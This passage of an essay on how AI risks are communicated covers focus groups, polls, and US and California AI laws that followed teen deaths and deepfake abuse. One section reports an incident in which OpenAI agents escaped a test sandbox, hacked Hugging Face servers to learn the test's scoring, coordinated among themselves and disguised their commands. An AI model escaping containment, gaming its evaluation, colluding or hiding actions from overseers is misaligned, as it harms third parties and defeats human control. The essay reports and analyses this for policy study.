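In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The jobs theme, which won the test, may therefore produce little of the political action the researchers hoped for. When discussing children, participants kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. These identified victims may have strengthened the theme of children even in messages that named nobody.

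The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They therefore have a professional interest in their conclusion that governing AI well will require deliberate, strategic communication. But they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. They write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, and they hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and audits that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns could stall at measures like age limits for chatbots.

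### An incident instead of a warning

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to scripts about AI. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

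In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that people in the first round had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible. Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable.

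It is unclear how much of that effect came from the incident, because the second script differed in other ways too. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI is making people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. If conservatives distrusted the three executives, removing them would have helped no matter what replaced them. Engagious does not report scores or the number of participants, and a few groups of volunteers could differ by chance from earlier groups. A sensible next step would be to randomly assign several hundred people to hear one of two scripts that differ only in whether they mention the executives or the incident.

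Participants in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, had already supported all six policies Engagious proposed, including government tests of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch". So the account of the incident may have changed people's fears but not which policies they supported. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general.

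### Which property matters

None of these tests varied the four properties separately, but the messages can be compared. The entries are rough, and those for jobs and extinction describe the theme rather than the wording of each message.

| Message | Identified victim? | Real? | Near in time? | Relevant to the reader? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story about one victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some | Slightly more concern than statistics |
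| Story about a future nerve-agent victim | Only in fiction | No | Not necessarily | For some | Most compelling of Ward's stories |
| Jobs | Not usually | Partly | Yes | For workers | Ranked first of six themes |
| Extinction | No | No | Experts disagree | For everyone alive at the time | Ranked last of six themes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | A company, not a person | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Made catastrophe more plausible to sceptics |

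An identified victim seems to matter least of the four. The messages about jobs and the attack on Hugging Face did well without one, and having one made very little difference in Ward's study.

A real event may matter more, though mostly because it makes the danger believable rather than because it arouses compassion. Theories of psychic numbing assume that people accept the number of victims but feel nothing about it. The conservatives in the first Engagious round instead didn't believe in the danger. Proof that an AI system had already escaped its developers' control addressed their doubt, even though it gave them nobody to pity. Ward's invented victim could still raise concern, perhaps because her participants had no such doubt about nerve agents, which are widely known to exist.

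Relevance to oneself can't depend only on who would be harmed. The message about extinction came last, though extinction would harm every reader alive at the time, while the message about jobs appealed to people of retirement age. Perhaps a danger has to *feel* relevant, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, but then campaigners need to know what produces that feeling.

The effect of timing is the hardest to judge, because a harm expected soon is usually also easier to believe. Researchers could separate the effects of the four features by writing one story, perhaps about an AI system that cuts off a hospital's electricity, and changing one feature at a time. The patient could be named or unnamed, the hospital could be in the reader's city or abroad, the power cut could be real or imaginary, and an imaginary one could be set next year or in thirty years.

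### What reading about extinction does

Messages about extinction can rank last when compared with other messages and still change people's views. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

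Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already doing. In the second experiment, people who read headlines about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few would look significant by luck alone. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance (p = .051). In the third and largest experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher than the control group, a difference that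 could easily have been chance. On the other measures, they were at least as worried about present harms as the control group.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but it does not settle whether warnings of extinction distract governments or funders, who have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, treats that as an open question.

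Longer texts can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether reading the excerpts changed their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the belief such articles address most directly.

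The finding about society is more secure than the one about safety testing. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the reading. They also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Another 718 participants read neutral texts about AI, and describing the systems in human terms made little difference. As in the test of 18 messages, the subject seemed to matter more than the style.

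Views changed more among an audience at Harvard, but its members had chosen to attend. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, out of an audience of about 180, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

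| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The audience was far from typical even before the talk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for a similar question that did not include the condition about unimpeded companies. Most of the Harvard audience did not change their answer. Of the 35 people who did, 29 raised their estimate. The change was greatest among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. In that group, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it,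 but these are too few people to draw much from.

Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the survey, and no comparison group heard a different talk. After an hour's discussion, listeners may also feel that they are expected to have learned something. Noah Wilson's pilot experiment had a similar problem. In it, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of educational material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, but people who are asked directly whether material changed their minds may say yes to be polite.

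Still, newcomers at Harvard responded to an argument about extinction that had no named victim. This is compatible with the failure of such messages in the forced-choice test, because an hour of explanation gives people time to raise doubts and hear replies, which a one-sentence message can't do. Nobody followed up with the audience to see whether the change lasted or led to action.

### Concern without priority

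By the autumn of 2026, worry about AI was widespread in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though they worried more about people using AI to harm others. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of respondents considered human extinction a "high risk", compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems.

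The two polls need not conflict, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be concerned about it without calling the risk high. The second poll produced roughly the same order as the forced-choice test, with jobs well ahead of extinction. But that order depends on the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey for the Associated Press in which people did not have to choose between concerns. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

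Much of the worry about AI is for other people. In the Ipsos poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 49% thought it was bad for them personally. Similarly, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Yet Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that only 27% of workers feared technology could make their own job obsolete. That share had risen seven percentage points in a year, so the danger may be starting to feel more personal.

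In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, 51.9% of respondents were afraid of AI harming the political process and 51.8% were afraid of a loved one becoming seriously ill, according to the Bangladeshi magazine Kishor Alo (2026). A diffuse danger with no identified victim can evidently frighten as many people as a danger to their own family, at least when an interviewer asks about it.

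It is less certain whether fear produces support for regulation. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more support among people who saw AI as a high risk, while political ideology made no difference. The survey can't show that the fear came first. Support for regulation is already broad, so campaigners may find it harder to make people prioritize it over other issues than to win their support.

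So far, people rank other issues above AI. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the American elections of November 2026. Economic issues also came first when Pew Research Center asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026).

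Voters who do care about AI may not know whom to vote for. In the Associated Press survey, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.

Congressional staff have noticed that voters give AI low priority. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The staffers answered before that summer's attack on Hugging Face and may have underestimated how much voters care about AI. But members of Congress have little reason to spend time on AI if their staff believe voters care about something else.

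## AI harms with named victims, and AI laws passed without them

Legislators have passed laws on AI even though voters show little interest in it. Some of these laws followed harm to teenagers whose names and faces became widely known, while others concern catastrophes that have not happened. If identified victims matter in politics as much as campaigners believe, the bills that followed harm to known teenagers should have been much easier to pass. The comparison is rough, because the bills also differed in how much they required of companies.

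### Two deaths and the laws on companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot from Character.AI, a company whose users create AI characters and talk to them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. A few months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Padilla's office reports in *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards* that Garcia held a press conference with him and testified for the bill at several hearings.

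A second family came forward shortly before the final votes. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. In September the bill passed the Assembly by 59 to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. The law requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and report to the state every year. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive state law on these products.

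At the same time, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Child advocates argued that this bill protected children better, according to LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*, but Newsom thought it might end up banning minors from using chatbots. In *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, blamed its defeat on the technology industry's lobbying. Bauer-Kahan invoked Adam Raine by name.

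The next California law grew out of a proposal by OpenAI, which the Raines were suing. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children's use of AI. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* points out that OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits against it. The two organisations then dropped the measure to pursue legislation instead, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the bills that followed built on the measure's framework.

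Lawmakers gave one of these bills, SB 1119, the name Adam's Law. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill, and he signed it on 10 September. Adam's mother, Maria Raine, brought a photograph of her son to the signing event, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) explains that the law requires companies to either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Before releasing a new chatbot that children may use, companies must assess the risk of several harms, including severe psychological harm. The law also requires independent audits. By default, children can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts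 Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

Bereaved families have had less say elsewhere. Cynthia Montoya asked Colorado lawmakers for a law to make chatbots safer after her 13-year-old daughter Juliana, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide in 2023. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that one sponsor promised to consult Montoya, but that the bill appeared without her input. According to an anonymous source, the non-profit that helped write it had worked with Google. The final law exempts twelve categories of chatbot, and a critic told NPR that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could each claim an exemption. Juliana's death may have helped persuade lawmakers to take up the subject, but Google seems to have had more influence than her mother over the details.

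New York passed a tougher law in October 2026. From January 2027, it bars chatbots from presenting themselves to minors as human, suggesting a personal relationship with them or encouraging them to keep secrets, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Supporters again cited cases in which chatbots had allegedly pushed teenagers towards suicide, as El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) reports.

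Congress has moved more slowly, although Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and Megan Garcia both testified there in September 2025. The House passed a package of child safety bills by a large majority in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described Senate agreement as doubtful. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of one of the main bills (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and the bereaved parents' testimony and support from both parties had not settled how strict the law should be.

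### Fake sexual images

In 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove one of them, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Ted Cruz says a visit from Berry and her mother inspired the Take It Down Act, which he and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024. Melania Trump lobbied for the bill and invited Berry to the president's address to Congress in March 2025, CNN reports.

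The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it that May. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule, according to The Media Line.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* quotes Cruz as saying that the advocacy of Berry and three others "made this law possible". Sponsors like to thank victims at a signing, so this is weak evidence by itself. But Cruz also traces the bill to a particular meeting, which makes it the clearest example of a victim's influence among these cases. That influence seems to have depended on access to a senator and the first lady at least as much as on public feeling. Many states had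 already banned such images, so Congress was extending an existing idea, as it had with Megan's Law.

The European Union adopted a similar rule without a famous victim. In 2026 it amended its AI Act to ban, from 2 December, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised pictures of huge numbers of women and some children. The victims were real and identifiable, but few became known by name.

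### Catastrophic risk without a victim

SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, was the first major American bill on catastrophic risk from AI. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to keep the ability to shut them down and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

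A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills on the same subject, although there was still no victim of such a disaster. This counts against reading the veto as confirmation that campaigns need identified victims. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing these risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Wiener drew on a report by a group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. The AI company Anthropic supported the bill.

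Similarly, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced models, in December 2025. Legislators had first agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois lawmakers have since taken up the same risks in a bill, SB 315.

California offers the best comparison, because the same governor decided on all five of its bills.

| Bill | Named victims? | Main demands | Newsom's decision |
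|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No | Reasonable care to prevent disasters, ability to shut models down | Veto, 2024 |
| SB 53 | No | Published safety plans, reports of incidents | Signature, 2025 |
| AB 1064 | Yes | No companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably cause certain harms | Veto, 2025 |
| SB 243 | Yes | Disclosure, procedure for suicidal users | Signature, 2025 |
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Yes | Age checks, time limits, risk assessments, audits | Signature, 2026 |

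In 2024 and 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the demanding bills and signed the milder ones, whether or not they had victims. He vetoed AB 1064 despite the teenagers' deaths, and he signed SB 53 although it had no victim. Newsom's office (2025) listed SB 53 and SB 243 together in its announcement of bills he had signed. Five bills from one state are weak evidence, but they suggest that the cost to industry mattered more than whether there was a victim.

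Adam's Law fits this pattern less well, because it demands a great deal but Newsom signed it. OpenAI's support may explain the difference. Forlini (2026) sees that support as a change in how the company deals with state regulation, in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

A company's support for a law may itself be a response to the victims. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children, and Character.AI settled several in January 2026. A company that faces grieving parents in court has a strong reason to help write a law rather than fight it. If this is why OpenAI gave its support, the victims mattered, but more through the threat of damages and bad publicity than through pity.

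Child protection also appeals to both parties, which probably explains the lopsided votes better than any one child's case does. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Newsom signed 13 child safety bills on the same day as Adam's Law. According to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*, one bans toys that contain AI companions and another lets parents refuse school laptops. Neither is named after a child. A child protection bill can evidently pass without a famous victim, although Raine's case may have helped all of these bills.

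### Searches after August 2025

Legislators might also respond to victims because the public does. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to compare interest in "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in May 2023, when many AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered Raine's death, and then increased.

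The timing suggests that one identified victim can make people curious about policy when years of expert warnings have not. However, Google Trends shows each term relative to the highest point on the chart, so a term can look close to zero just because another was searched far more. Setzer's case, with a named child and a grieving mother, had also produced a peak in searches for "AI suicide", in October 2024, but no noticeable rise in searches for "AI regulation".

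Trippenbach and colleagues also date a small rise in searches for "AI extinction" to mid-August 2025 and attribute it to the coverage of suicides. But the Raines did not sue until 26 August, so if the date is right, something else had already increased interest in AI that month. The data end a few weeks later, so they don't show whether the interest lasted, and the researchers call them illustrative but limited. The rise came too late to have helped SB 243 much, since legislators had been considering the bill since January.

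### A break-in that injured nobody

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour and ran the models in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that was the sandbox's only link to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test.

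Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that they found more than 1,200 agents, meant to work independently, had found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Some agents also disguised which commands they had run.

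Nobody was hurt in the attack that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, but that week Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Dozens of public interest groups and academics called for a congressional investigation, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. When Anthropic then reported that its own models had got into outside systems three times, Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass her AI oversight bill.

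Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Three weeks later, his subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

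OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to coordinate on a slower pace, and Altman agreed.

So a real incident can have some of the same effect as an identifiable victim. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that policymakers can no longer treat hacking by AI systems as a future concern. There was also a culprit to blame. Branch lists the choices OpenAI made, from building the system to leaving its safeguards off. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless".

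The incident also drew a reaction without a large audience, since most of Engagious's participants had not heard of it. The people who reacted were mostly legislators, campaigners and the companies, who already followed AI closely. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to Branch. The companies' pauses are poor evidence of political pressure, because a developer whose agents have just escaped has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem.

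The incident had not produced a federal law by early October either. Senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead. The Kill Switch Act appeared within days of the disclosure, so it was probably largely written beforehand. It requires an off switch for systems whose computing costs exceed $100 million, much as SB 1047 would have done two years earlier, so the break-in may have revived an old proposal rather than inspired a new one. It is also too soon to call the lack of a federal law a failure, since the Take It Down Act took almost a year to get through Congress.

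### Whether laws for present victims reach catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against present harms will also help prevent catastrophes. They base this hope partly on environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They don't claim that this will happen automatically.

Adam's Law is the best case for their hope, because it requires both risk assessments and independent audits. But the assessments cover harm to children from companion chatbots, and companies must do them before releasing a chatbot to the public. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype running inside OpenAI, so the law would not have required anyone to assess it. An auditor who checks parental controls also learns little about whether a model can hack. The Take It Down Act supports their hope even less,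 since it covers only what people post and what platforms must remove.

SB 53, which passed without a named victim, comes much closer. It applies to catastrophic risks from models that a developer uses only internally. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, though a separate provision on models that deceive their developers might cover some cases in which nobody is hurt.

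Court rulings could extend to other AI harms more easily than statutes. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's lawsuit go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A final ruling that AI companies are liable for what their products do could have applied to other harms too, but the settlement ended the case without one. At his hearing, Hawley made a similar argument about hacking: "if you break it, you pay for it." Wiener's doubts about whether lawsuits can deter a catastrophe would still apply.

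Some people work on both kinds of harm, but they generally did not start with harms to children. Alex Bores, who co-sponsored New York's chatbot law in 2026, had already sponsored the RAISE Act. The youth-led group Encode, which backed Adam's Law and wanted it stronger, had earlier co-sponsored SB 1047. Hawley proposed licensing advanced AI systems in 2023, before either boy died. His later record could suggest that he moved from present victims to future ones, because he chaired the hearing where Raine's father and Setzer's mother testified, and a year later he cited warnings about existential risk in his letter to OpenAI.
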